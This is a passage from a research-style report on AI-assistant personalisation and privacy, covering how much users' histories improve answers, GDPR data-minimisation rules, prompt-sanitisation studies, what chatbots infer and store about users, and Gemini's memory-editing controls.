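The controller is better at ignoring irrelevant records than at handling contradictory ones. Liu and colleagues started with one useful record among the candidates. When they added a near-duplicate and then an irrelevant record, harm rose only from 12.0% to 13.1%. When they also added a record on the right subject in which the user had behaved inconsistently, harm rose to 19.0%. People's preferences change, so such conflicts are probably common in long histories. Qin and colleagues point out that a search by similarity can't resolve them, because the old and new preferences are about the same subject.

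### How much of the benefit is personal

More than half of the apparent benefit of using a user's profile was not specific to that user. The user's own profile gave a gain of 0.041 per token, which makes each token of the real answer about 4% more likely. Matched records from other users still gave a gain of 0.024.

That share is best treated as approximate. The researchers found suitable matches for only 87.5% of records, and they don't claim to have measured a causal effect of identity. They matched records on subject but not on what the user did, so some of the 0.024 may reflect tastes that people with similar interests share. They also describe the swap as replacing "a target-user record". If they left the user's other records in place, some of the remaining gain was still personal.

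Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem separately in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*. They trained a system to sort news articles into 15 categories using six articles from the user's history, then changed the history.

| History supplied | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| User's own | 79.4 |
| Similar user's | 75.8 |
| Random user's | 69.2 |
| Category labels only, user's own | 76.7 |
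| Category labels only, random user's | 68.0 |
| None (model trained without history) | 77.1 |

The user's own history improved the score by only 2.3 points over no history. Replacing it with a random user's history lowered the score by 10.1 points, but most of that drop came from supplying misleading information, so it is not strong evidence of personalisation. The category labels of the six articles, without any text, reproduced 86% of the gap between the user's own history and a random user's, which means the system was mainly picking up which subjects the user dealt with.

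For users whose data was in the training set, using their own history scored 3.2 points higher than using a similar user's, but for new users the advantage was only 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from zero. ENOUGH's main test, by contrast, used later requests from existing users. On four other LaMP tasks, Romanova and colleagues found almost no difference between using a user's own history and using a random user's, though their system compressed each history heavily and may have lost personal details.

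Older evidence suggests the opposite. In *Understanding the Role of User Profile*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave a small model one past record at a time. A similar record from another user improved results on two LaMP tasks but worsened them on four, and a random record from the user's own history did better on most tasks. The most helpful part of a record was the text or label that the user had produced or approved, rather than the request that led to it. How much it matters that the history is the user's own evidently varies with the task and the model, so a developer should run the matched test before attributing an improvement to knowledge of the user.

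### Conversations and longer histories

All six LaMP tasks involve labelling, rating or writing a line or two, and each output can be compared with a real answer, such as the headline the journalist published. Open conversation has no such answer. For example, nobody knows what the therapist would have written in reply to their own question about back pain. ENOUGH needs real answers for training, so a developer who wanted to use it for chat would have to find a substitute, such as users' ratings.

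*UXBench Pro* (2026) offers a rough equivalent of the matched test for conversations. Evaluators who couldn't see the user's profile preferred the answer written without it in 62.5% of comparisons. Those who could see the profile still preferred that answer, but in only 54.8% of comparisons. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this shift, so that share depended on having the right person's profile. Profiles also became less valuable as the conversation revealed more about the user, which favours starting with a brief profile.

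How quickly the benefit levels off depends on the system. In *PersonaFactor* (2026), which tested longer answers, quality rose rapidly with the first few records and then flattened, with mild dips. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that learns to compress a user's history. On two LaMP tasks, it did best with the full history and worse when the history was first cut to the 10 to 50 closest records. A system that has learned to give irrelevant records little weight can apparently benefit from more records than a model that reads them all in its prompt.

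The evidence conflicts on how much history to use for questions about what users have said before. Qin and colleagues score each past message by how much it raises the probability of the right answer, and their system can decide to use none. It averaged 84.9% on four multiple-choice tests, compared with 64.1% for a model given the whole history. They also trained their model on questions of the same kind, which may explain part of the lead. In *AdaMem* (2026), using the full history gave about 97% accuracy, compared with 84% for the memories the system had extracted. However, an ideal set of memories gave about 96%. A short selection can therefore work nearly as well as the full record, but existing systems often fail to save or find the right entries.

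### Using less and collecting less

A short profile in the prompt can still depend on a large stored history. The LaMP histories average from about 16 records per user for tweets to about 205 for news articles, and ENOUGH has to keep them all to choose a few. It searches the history even when it ends up using none of the records. Training also requires other people's records for the matched comparisons, but ENOUGH discards these before it answers real requests.

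Current products have the same gap. Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that a user's emails and photos often exceed the million tokens Gemini 3 can read at once by orders of magnitude, so Google's system selects pieces for each request. Venkatachary acknowledges that the system can develop "tunnel vision", for example by planning a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them. Better selection would fix the itinerary without removing any emails from what the system can search. Likewise, OpenAI's option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, but doesn't delete the chat it came from. Turning memory off also leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may draw new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

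Selecting which records to use gives some privacy, since a record left out of the prompt can't appear in that answer. But it doesn't protect the record from a breach, a legal demand or a later change in how the company uses it. Collecting less means withholding information earlier. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) does this by looking for the least a prompt can disclose and still get a useful answer.

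A company could also delete useless records, but these are hard to identify if every prompt includes the same number of records. Suppose an assistant always adds two records and succeeds 70% of the time. Without them, it might succeed 50% of the time, meaning each record adds 10 percentage points, or 70%, meaning the records add nothing, or 90%, meaning each record takes away 10 points. All three possibilities fit the log, and logging more requests doesn't help, because each one also uses two records. Behnam proves that the same problem arises with any fixed number of records. The company may be able to tell from the log that one record is worth more than another, but not whether either is worth keeping.

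Varying the number of records can remove the ambiguity. Behnam's method does this and also gives rarely used records more chances to appear. On a set of general-knowledge questions, it raised the share of records whose value could be determined from the log from 0.1% to 79.7%, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. On a test of long conversations, accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Each record's value is an average over many requests, so using it to decide what to delete is risky, because a record that is irrelevant to most requests, such as a drug allergy, may be decisive for one.

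## Data minimisation in law and in prompts

A drug allergy may be worth storing even if it matters to only one request in a thousand, but much the same argument would justify storing almost anything about a user. European law limits how far a company can take that argument. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) requires companies to have a purpose for the personal data they hold and to hold only what is necessary for that purpose. The rules apply to storing data as well as using it, so sending the model fewer records, as ENOUGH does, meets only part of them.

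### What the GDPR requires

Suppose a patient tells an assistant that they have sciatica and asks for exercises. The company running the assistant can hardly answer without using that fact, but several rules determine what it may do with the fact afterwards.

Data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. A profile used to suggest exercises for a patient with sciatica should include the condition, because exercises for the wrong condition could do harm, but not the name of an employer the patient mentioned in passing. Because the data must also be "adequate", a profile can hold too little for its purpose, so the principle doesn't always favour shorter profiles.

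Purpose limitation requires the company to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. If neither the user's consent nor a specific law covers a new use, the company must consider how closely that use is linked to the original one, the context in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect them, and what safeguards exist.

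Storage limitation means keeping data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. If a user mentioned sciatica in March to get a set of exercises, the company needs another reason to have it on file in December. The company must also take reasonable steps to correct or erase data that is wrong. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a law firm's analysis of AI memory (Loomba and Leong, 2026), gives the hypothetical example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The memory system then records that the user is no longer allergic. Loomba and Leong treat this as a legal problem of accuracy as well as a technical fault. They also note that saved memories are usually kept in searchable storage, much like a customer database, so the duties to show, correct and delete them are easier to apply than they would be to facts a model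 learned in training.

Article 25 of the GDPR, *Data protection by design and by default*, requires companies to process by default only the data needed for each specific purpose. This limit applies to how much data they collect, how extensively they process it, how long they store it and who can access it. A memory feature that is on by default has to meet this standard, which may be why ChatGPT's memory was on by default in 2025 everywhere except the European Union.

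An assistant that reads old chats and records "prefers clinical detail" is also profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their health, interests or preferences. Profiling is legal, but companies must assess the risks in advance if the profiling is likely to endanger people's rights. Processing health data on a large scale always requires such an assessment, and a popular chatbot that remembers its users' illnesses would probably count as large-scale.

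The strictest rules protect what the GDPR calls special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, and for a general chatbot the most obvious exception is the user's explicit consent for a stated purpose. Health data includes the fact that a user has sciatica, but not that a user works as a physical therapist. Claude's opt-in for saving sensitive subjects follows roughly the same distinction. Users must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and consent is suspect if they must agree to unnecessary processing to use the service.

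### Facts that the user never stated

The therapist in the running example never mentions their job, but types "lumbar radiculopathy", and the assistant saves "probably a clinician". That entry is personal data if the company can connect it to the therapist, even if it is wrong. The leading case is *Nowak* (2017), about a trainee accountant in Ireland who wanted to see his marked exam script. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. Personal data includes opinions and assessments, provided they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect. The entry relates to the therapist in all three ways, because it describes them, is meant to tailor the assistant's answers to them and changes what they read.

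In *YS and Others* (2014), the court held that an immigration official's legal analysis of an application was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. By analogy, a model's general reasoning about how to treat a bad back wouldn't be the user's personal data, but its conclusion that the user has a bad back would be.

Ordinary data can also count as special category data if someone could infer sensitive information from it. In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian law required officials to publish declarations that could name their spouse or partner. The court treated the partner's name as sensitive because a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. On that reasoning, a saved interest in lumbar cushions might be health data. It is unclear how broadly the ruling applies. A determined reader could deduce something about health or beliefs from nearly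 any long chat history, and if all of it were sensitive, memory would need explicit consent in almost every case.

A profile may still fall under data protection law after the user's name is replaced with a code. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that in September 2025 the court confirmed, in a case involving the EU's Single Resolution Board, that such pseudonymised data can be personal data in certain circumstances. An assistant's memory must be linked to the right account to be useful, so the company that runs it can almost always connect the profile to the user.

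The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025, in the Digital Omnibus package. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, data would no longer have counted as personal for any company without reasonable means of identifying the person. Companies could also have relied on their legitimate interests, rather than consent, to train AI on personal data. The Commission had already dropped a planned change to the definition of special categories, as Brandstätter reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* (2025). The EU's data protection authorities treated the new definition of personal data as unacceptable, according to the legal news site Lexgo.

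The member states agreed their own position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that it keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymised data. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, still objects that the text creates "massive loopholes for AI". The member states must settle a final version with the Parliament, and the 2016 rules apply until they do. The disputed changes mostly concern training and identifiability, so they would probably affect a memory tied to a named account less than the data a company uses to build its next model.

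The closest American rules are state laws. California requires companies to collect and use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, in force since October 2025, is stricter because it ties collection to the specific product or service the consumer requested and allows sensitive data only where strictly necessary. Loomba and Leong add that California's law gives residents a right to correct their data and expressly counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information.

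### The necessity test applied to back pain

Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Principles of Data Protection* that processing personal data is "necessary" only if a company could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means, and that the company should keep the storage period to a strict minimum. For an AI assistant, the purpose might be to answer one question about back pain at the right level for the person asking.

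A short self-description such as "I'm a physical therapist" contains only one fact, which the therapist chose to provide. But the product attaches it to every request, including the one about a child's algebra homework, where it isn't needed. For the question about back pain, the instruction "use clinical terms" would get the same answer without disclosing a profession. A strict reading of the test would favour that instruction, even though knowing the profession would help with a wider range of requests.

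Asking a question for each task meets the data minimisation test more easily than keeping a profile. The assistant asks about medical training when it needs to know, uses the reply, and starts the next conversation without it. The company can say exactly why it asked. If it keeps the transcript, it has to justify that separately. Such questions are not always less intrusive than a profile. For example, the assistant should find out whether a patient takes blood thinners before it recommends a painkiller, and the answer is health data.

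Lasting memory is the hardest to justify. The assistant could ask the user again, so it doesn't strictly need an old record. The word "reasonably" gives the company some leeway, since asking somebody the same question repeatedly is a poor alternative. If the purpose is to spare users from repeating themselves, only some form of memory can achieve it, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how the company describes its purpose.

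In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), Meta argued before the Court of Justice that it needed to process data from outside Facebook to perform its contract with users, partly because it offered them personalised content. The court accepted that personalisation could be useful to users but doubted that a social network needed it, since Meta could offer an equivalent service without it. A company selling an assistant with memory could argue that memory is part of what its customers are buying. That argument is weaker when someone signed up for a chatbot and memory was on by default.

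### Why "better answers" is too broad a purpose

A company could try to avoid the difficulty by giving its purpose as "better answers". The trouble is that almost any fact could improve some answer. Suppose that knowing about the patient's two cats would help with one request in a thousand, such as one about vacuum cleaners, and that the patient sends 2,000 requests over the next few years. The chance that the cats matter at least once is

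1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 86%.

If the purpose of using personal data is to improve any answer the user might ever want, even a patient's shoe size or their sister's name is probably useful, and the necessity test excludes nothing.

Developers can reply that the calculation supports giving assistants memory. Nobody, including the user, can know in advance which facts will be needed. A rule that keeps only what the current request requires would discard an allergy mentioned in a chat about restaurants, and it might not come up again when the user later asks about a recipe. Asking each time is an alternative only if the assistant recognises when to ask, and even recent models are poor at that.

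The reply works much better for the allergy than for the cats. On the same figures, the assistant would have to ask about pets twice in 2,000 requests, which would hardly bother anyone. If it forgot to ask, the user would end up with a slightly worse vacuum cleaner, whereas forgetting the allergy could put them in hospital. A developer doesn't know whether either fact will be needed, but does know how serious the loss could be, and so can say in advance which kinds of fact are worth keeping.

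That suggests purposes broader than "this question" but narrower than "better answers". An assistant could remember dietary restrictions for anything to do with food, or keep the details of a house move until the move is over. Each of these purposes excludes some information. ChatGPT's project-only memory already works a little like this. A company that wanted to go further could attach an expiry date to each kind of entry and ask the user before renewing it. The assistant would still miss some useful facts, but the user could at least tell what the company was keeping and why.

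### From answers to advertisements

Companies can also use a profile that improves answers to choose advertisements. Meta announced in October 2025 that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with its AI in most regions to help choose the posts and advertisements they see. It gave the example of showing hiking boots to somebody who had chatted about hiking. It said it doesn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to target advertisements. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, it promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, never to sell them users' data, and to let users turn off personalised advertisements. Those promises restrict what advertisers receive, but they don't prevent OpenAI from using the chats to decide which advertisement to show.

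The patient with sciatica has a strong objection under the GDPR's test for a new purpose. Exercises have little to do with mattress advertisements, the patient was asking for advice rather than shopping, and the data concerns their health. Meta's list of excluded subjects closely matches the special categories, which removes the clearest cases. Borderline cases are harder, such as a conversation about office chairs. It isn't obviously about health, but a bad back may be the reason for it, and after *OT* a court might consider what the company could deduce.

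In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court of Justice held that data minimisation bars a social network from using all the personal data it has obtained to target advertisements, without any time limit or distinction between types of data. The ruling doesn't cover a memory used only to improve answers. But a company that kept every chat indefinitely for that purpose would also be setting no time limit and making no distinction between types of data, and it might have to explain why improving answers justifies broader use of personal data than advertising does.

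### Taking details out of the prompt

Whether a model needs a detail is partly an empirical question. Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing personal details from prompts until the answers got worse. They used 315 real requests to chatbots, each with at least three kinds of personal detail, and 218 multiple-choice questions on medicine and law.

For each detail, such as "New York", the method has three options. It can keep the detail, generalise it to "a city in the U.S.", or remove it and leave a label marking that a place was there. The goal is

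the most private version of the prompt for which usefulness(answer with details restored) ≥ threshold.

The search first tests each detail separately, leaving the rest of the prompt intact. If the answer fails both when a detail is removed and when it is generalised, the search keeps that detail. It then applies the strongest protection it can to everything else and checks the answer. If the answer fails, the search tries versions in which one detail is slightly more exposed, starting with the most private, and stops at the first that works. Each detail can be kept, generalised or removed, so five details allow up to 3⁵ = 243 versions. A small model picks the more private of two versions. Its choices matched those of human raters 71% of the time, and 89% when the raters largely agreed with one another.

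For the real requests, the method puts the original details back into the answer before GPT-4o compares it with the answer to the full prompt. If someone wants a letter to their landlord, the model can address it to a placeholder, and software fills in the name afterwards. The table shows, for five of the nine models, what percentage of the details in these requests each treatment covered.

| Model writing the answer | Removed | Generalised | Kept |
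|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8 | 11.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3 | 11.0 | 69.7 |

GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the details, while the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B could do without only 19.3%. On the exam questions, the figures were 97.1% and 32.1%. More capable models seem to need fewer details, so current ones may need even fewer than GPT-5 did. The missing details were also reasonably hard to recover. Two other language models, guessing from the rest of the prompt, recovered 3% to 8% of the removed details and 6% to 15% of the generalised ones, depending on the dataset.

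These numbers don't mean that an assistant could discard 86% of a user's profile, because Zhou and colleagues chose requests full of names, places, dates and contact details, many of which only need to pass through the answer unchanged. A detail like "I'm a physical therapist" should change how the model writes, and no placeholder can do that. The judge also checked whether the task was done as well as before, not whether the answer suited the user. The result is strong evidence that people reveal more identifying detail than most tasks require, but it is weak evidence about how much a model needs to know to personalise.

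The search itself is no use as a privacy tool, because it sends the model the full prompt for comparison, then many partial versions. In practice, something would have to predict which details are unnecessary before the prompt leaves the user's device. Zhou and colleagues asked the same nine models to make this prediction, and the models tended to keep more detail than they needed. They usually generalised details that they could have removed, even when the instructions explained that removal protects privacy more. On the medical questions, nearly all their predictions revealed more than the version the search had found for GPT-5.

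### When sensitive details help

In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how permanently removing sensitive details from a prompt affects the answer. They took 384 prompts with exactly five sensitive statements each, removed one statement at a time, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer both the original and the edited prompt. A separate model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the answers. The table gives some of the average changes in that score, which has no natural unit.

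| Detail removed | Kind of request | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Social and family ties | Carrying out a task | −14.25 |
| Health | Personal conversation | −5.78 |
| Social and family ties | Personal conversation | −2.07 |
| Health | Analysis and reasoning | +0.12 |
| Health | Carrying out a task | +0.19 |
| Finances | Looking up information | +0.56 |

A health detail can matter a good deal to someone who wants support but be useless to someone who wants a task done. Liu and colleagues interpret the small gains as a sign that irrelevant details distract the model. That agrees with earlier findings on random profile entries, but gains this small next to losses of 6 or 14 are safer to read as no effect.

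Replacing details with invented ones sometimes worked better than removing them. In personal conversations, answers scored 1.64 points higher when a health condition was replaced than when it was removed, because the model could respond sympathetically to the invented condition. When the model had to carry out a task, removing the health detail had not lowered the score, but replacing it lowered the score by almost 14 points because the model worked from a condition the user didn't have. For example, if a privacy filter changed a patient's sciatica to arthritis, the patient would get the wrong exercises.

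Details also affect each other's value. Liu and colleagues measured this by removing two at once:

interaction = change from removing both − (change from removing A + change from removing B).

The arithmetic suggests that a negative result means two details overlap and a positive one means they work together, but they interpret the signs the other way round. Suppose that either "physical therapist" or "treats patients" is enough to get the therapist a clinical answer. Removing one changes nothing and removing both lowers the score by 10 points, so the interaction is −10, though the two facts overlap almost completely. If the assistant needs both facts to be any help, removing either lowers the score by 10 points and removing both lowers it no further, so the interaction is +10. On this reading, the −6.05 they found for health combined with interests and beliefs points to overlap, and a filter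 could often remove one of the two with little loss.

Removing a detail from a prompt does little to protect privacy if the remaining details imply it. If a prompt says that someone is a student, deleting the line about their lectures hides very little, because students usually attend lectures. A filter that judges each detail separately will miss these connections.

Liu and colleagues then trained a small model that runs on the user's side. It finds sensitive statements, decides whether to keep, remove or replace each one, and restores the context when the answer comes back. On 200 prompts, the setting that favours usefulness gave answers at least as good as the originals 86.8% of the time. The setting that favours privacy still left 40.5% of the sensitive statements in the prompt. No single setting achieved both figures, and the language model that judged the results had also produced the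 training examples. The small model found only 72.7% of the sensitive statements, so a user who relied on it would send more sensitive information than they realised.

### Personal answers without the intrusion

An assistant that has plenty of data can still be discreet about it. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 300 requests from 150 invented users. Each user had 12 weeks of app records on clothing, food, housing and travel, generated from patterns in real, anonymised records. GPT-5.1 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for personalisation and, separately, for privacy. An answer lost privacy points if it summarised the user's habits at length, brought in irrelevant records, quoted exact times and places or speculated about the user's personality.

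More personal answers tended to score lower on privacy, but six models, including Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored above 3 on both personalisation and privacy. Four others, including Gemini Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were personal but intrusive. Gemini Flash had the highest personalisation score, at 3.90, but Kimi-K2.6 reached 3.83 without being intrusive. Three human annotators checked the judge on 40 answers, and it matched their privacy rankings 71.1% of the time.

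Every model's personalisation score was higher with only the relevant records than with all 12 weeks, which supports minimisation. But the researchers had identified those records while building the test. With records selected by ordinary retrieval, 16 of the 19 models did worse than with the full history. A developer who can't select records reliably may therefore get better answers by supplying everything, and the only easy answer under the necessity test is that they should build a better search.

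LUNAR's privacy score covers only the wording of an answer. All the models in that comparison received the complete records, so a model that used every journey but mentioned none could score very well. Zhang and colleagues recommend controlling how explicitly an assistant reveals what it has used. Most people would probably find less explicit answers more comfortable, but those answers also tell them less about what data the assistant has. If an assistant suggests gentler exercises without adding "since you took a taxi to the clinic at 4.10 on Tuesday", the user has no reason to ask what records it was given.

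## What assistants infer about users, and what users can correct

A physical therapist who starts with a two-line self-description gives the company very little information on the first day. A year later, the account may contain hundreds of chats and memories drawn from them. Gemini may also draw on many years of email if the therapist has connected Gmail, which takes a single tap (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*).

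### Who creates the memories

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users recruited through a website for paid research. Each participant had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. They requested copies of their histories under the GDPR right of access and donated them to the study. The files show each time ChatGPT saved a memory, and the researchers found 2,050 such entries for 65 of the participants, an average of about 32 each.

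Users had explicitly asked for only 84 of these entries (4%), and ChatGPT created the rest without a detectable request. The researchers found requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory". The search terms they list are English, but 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so they may have missed some requests. Even if they missed half, users would have asked for only 8% of the entries.

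GPT-4o then applied the GDPR's definitions and labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, such as health or religion. Entries accumulate, so the share of participants with special-category data in their memories was much higher, at 54%, and 35% had health information. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks.

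These labels are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74%. Errors on that scale could make a figure as small as 7% much too high or much too low. The 28% also undercounts what is personal data under the law, because nearly any entry linked to a user's account qualifies, even "has two cats". It is closer to the share of entries that contained something plainly identifying, such as a name.

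About half of the entries (52%) described the user's state of mind, usually a wish or a goal. One recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions. Many people would mind a stranger reading that more than reading their name, even though it isn't special-category data.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the memories are mostly faithful and report that 84% are grounded in what users said. That figure measures how many of an entry's words also appear somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. A long history contains most common words, so high overlap is easy to reach. The overlap with only the message that triggered the entry was 47%. In a more useful test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, a request for "bands like Nirvana"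 became "User likes Nirvana". Some of the unsupported entries came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. An average user, with 32 entries, would therefore have about seven that went beyond what they said, though few would be baseless.

The study covers ChatGPT's older list of saved notes, and a typical account probably holds more now that OpenAI has rebuilt the feature.

### What one conversation reveals

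A company that keeps the chats can also draw new conclusions from them later. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model could work out about a user from a single conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 240 simulated users, each based on a real response to an American health survey, with instructions to treat personal information as private by default. GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that had no access to the survey data. GPT-5.4 then read each finished transcript and gave up to three guesses for each of 21 attributes, including age, occupation and history of counselling.

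On average, its first guess was right for 6.9 of the 21 attributes, and one of its three guesses was right for 8.5. In the most revealing conversation, it got 15 attributes right within three guesses, 11 of them on the first. Those 15 attributes described a married 43-year-old woman with a master's degree, a child at home and a clinical job in a hospital. She had anxiety and depression, and her counselling had ended within the past year. Some of her colleagues could probably recognise her from these details.

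Some of the guesses were easy. The level of distress had only three possible values, so three guesses were bound to include the right one. Most people are heterosexual, so a model can usually get sexual orientation right without reading the conversation. The conversations were about mental health, so it is unsurprising that 239 of the 240 revealed at least one sensitive fact about it.

To check how realistic the simulated conversations were, the researchers compared them with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The model found evidence about nine attributes per conversation in both sets, but the attributes differed. Real clients revealed their sex in 86% of sessions, compared with 25% for the simulated users, and their age in 88%, compared with 47%. They revealed how depressed they were much less often than the simulated users did. Real conversations may therefore reveal more about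 a person's demographics and less about their condition than the simulated ones did.

The chatbot began every conversation without a user profile, but this did not limit what the transcript revealed. Keeping the conversation short would not have limited this much either, since length correlated only weakly with the number of attributes the model found evidence for (r = 0.20).

### Whether users can tell

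People can hold back information only if they realise they are giving it away. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) surveyed 240 American adults to test whether they realise this. Each participant read four short online comments written by a language model. A model could infer one of eight attributes from each comment, and participants rated how likely it was that each of the eight could be inferred.

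People identified the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). One commenter wrote that turning 30 had made people respect "me driving them around more", and a model could infer from this that the commenter drove a taxi. The therapist who types "lumbar radiculopathy" may be just as unaware of revealing their job.

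The researchers then told participants which attribute the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it to hide that attribute without changing the meaning. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% of the comments when given the same task. Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details and replaces them with placeholders, succeeded with 24% of the comments in which it found something to replace. When it used vaguer wording instead of placeholders, it succeeded with 12%.

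Most people reworded the comment, which was the least effective approach. In a sample of 124 rewrites, rewording hid the attribute 37% of the time, compared with 63% for deleting something and 67% for replacing a specific term with a general one. One participant succeeded by changing "MBA" to "my degree". Another removed "career-wise" but left "MBA" in. The researchers chose the sample to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so these percentages are useful for comparing approaches but are higher than the actual success rates.

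People might try harder to protect their own information than an invented stranger's. But these participants, unlike ordinary users, knew exactly what they had to hide.

Software could rewrite users' requests for them. Dash and colleagues trained models to remove the user from a request, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They report that more than 94% of the rewritten requests no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. But the rewrites scored only about 0.4 to 0.6 for similarity to the originals, where identical texts score 1. A request with the user removed will also get a generic answer, so this protection reduces personalisation.

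### Which inferences people accept

People don't object to every inference. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) had 18 regular ChatGPT users load their chat histories into a tool that displayed what a language model could conclude about them. Each participant rated about 12 inferences, half of which they had picked themselves and half of which the tool had picked for being sensitive, for a total of 215 ratings.

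Participants were more curious than upset. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.2 for those they found intrusive but expected. One participant said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she read that she might be socially isolated.

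Participants were uncomfortable with 15 inferences that they considered right and 22 that they considered wrong, such as one based on a job advertisement that somebody had pasted into a chat. The inferences they considered right tended to concern emotional subjects, details that could expose someone to discrimination, or unpublished research. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it might also make more accurate inferences that people don't want.

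Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and for what. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| Subject of the inference | AI company, to improve answers | Advertisers, to target adverts | Outside tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people minded the recipient or the purpose. About half the participants found it hard to picture an outside tool that acts for them. The group was small, fairly young and familiar with AI, and people who agree to load their chats into a research tool may be more relaxed about inference than most. ChatGPT had not necessarily made or stored the same inferences as the research tool.

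Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences and restrict who could use accurate ones. They also wanted inferences tied to a single task to expire, and the company to ask before sharing any with outsiders. Current products offer some of these controls.

### Editing a memory summary

Gemini's memory summary, which Google began releasing in November 2026, lets users see and edit what the assistant has stored about them. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, describes it as a page of facts sorted into categories such as relationships, work and interests, with a history of changes. According to Google's help page, the feature is only available to adults in the United States who pay for an AI plan, but Keverenge and Ellis both opened it on free accounts in other countries.

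Ellis tested whether deletion works by typing an instruction for Gemini to remove the stored fact that Ellis had two cats. Gemini could then no longer give the number of cats, but it retained a trace showing that Ellis had changed something about cats. Such a trace hardly matters for cats, but if a user deleted information about a pregnancy or a diagnosis, it would reveal much of what they had wanted to hide.

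Removing a fact from the summary also does not remove the conversation it came from. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop drawing on it. The table shows what remains after several actions, according to Google and, for the first row, Ellis's test.

| Action | What it removes or stops | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a fact from the summary | Gemini's use of that fact | The original chat, and a trace of the change |
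| Delete a chat | The chat, and its use in personalisation | Any copy that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years |
| Delete an email or photo in a connected app | The email or photo | Its effect on Gemini's answers, possibly for days, and anything already saved in Gemini's own records |
| Disconnect an app | Gemini's access to the app | Data from the app already saved in Gemini's own records |
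| Turn off "Keep activity" | Saving new chats in the user's history | Past chats until the user deletes them, and new ones for 72 hours |

Editing the summary mainly reduces the risk of bad answers. It would let the patient correct "is training for a marathon" in a few seconds. It protects much less against a breach or a legal demand, because the original chats remain. To delete those too, the user has to remember where a fact came up, which could be in a dozen places. Monteiro and colleagues' tool linked each inference to the messages behind it, and participants relied on those links to decide what to correct. The same links in a memory page would make it easier to delete a fact at its source.

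It is less clear whether deleting a chat removes a conclusion that Gemini has drawn from many chats. If twenty chats together suggest that someone is lonely, the nineteen left after deleting one could still suggest it. The only thorough method is the one Ellis gives for removing everything, which is to turn off memory, delete the chats and turn off Keep activity.

Keverenge reports that users can see the summary only if Keep activity is on. With that setting on, Google saves the user's chats and uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models, with some help from human reviewers. Gemini needs past chats to write the summary, but training models on them is a separate purpose, and Google could let people agree to one without the other.

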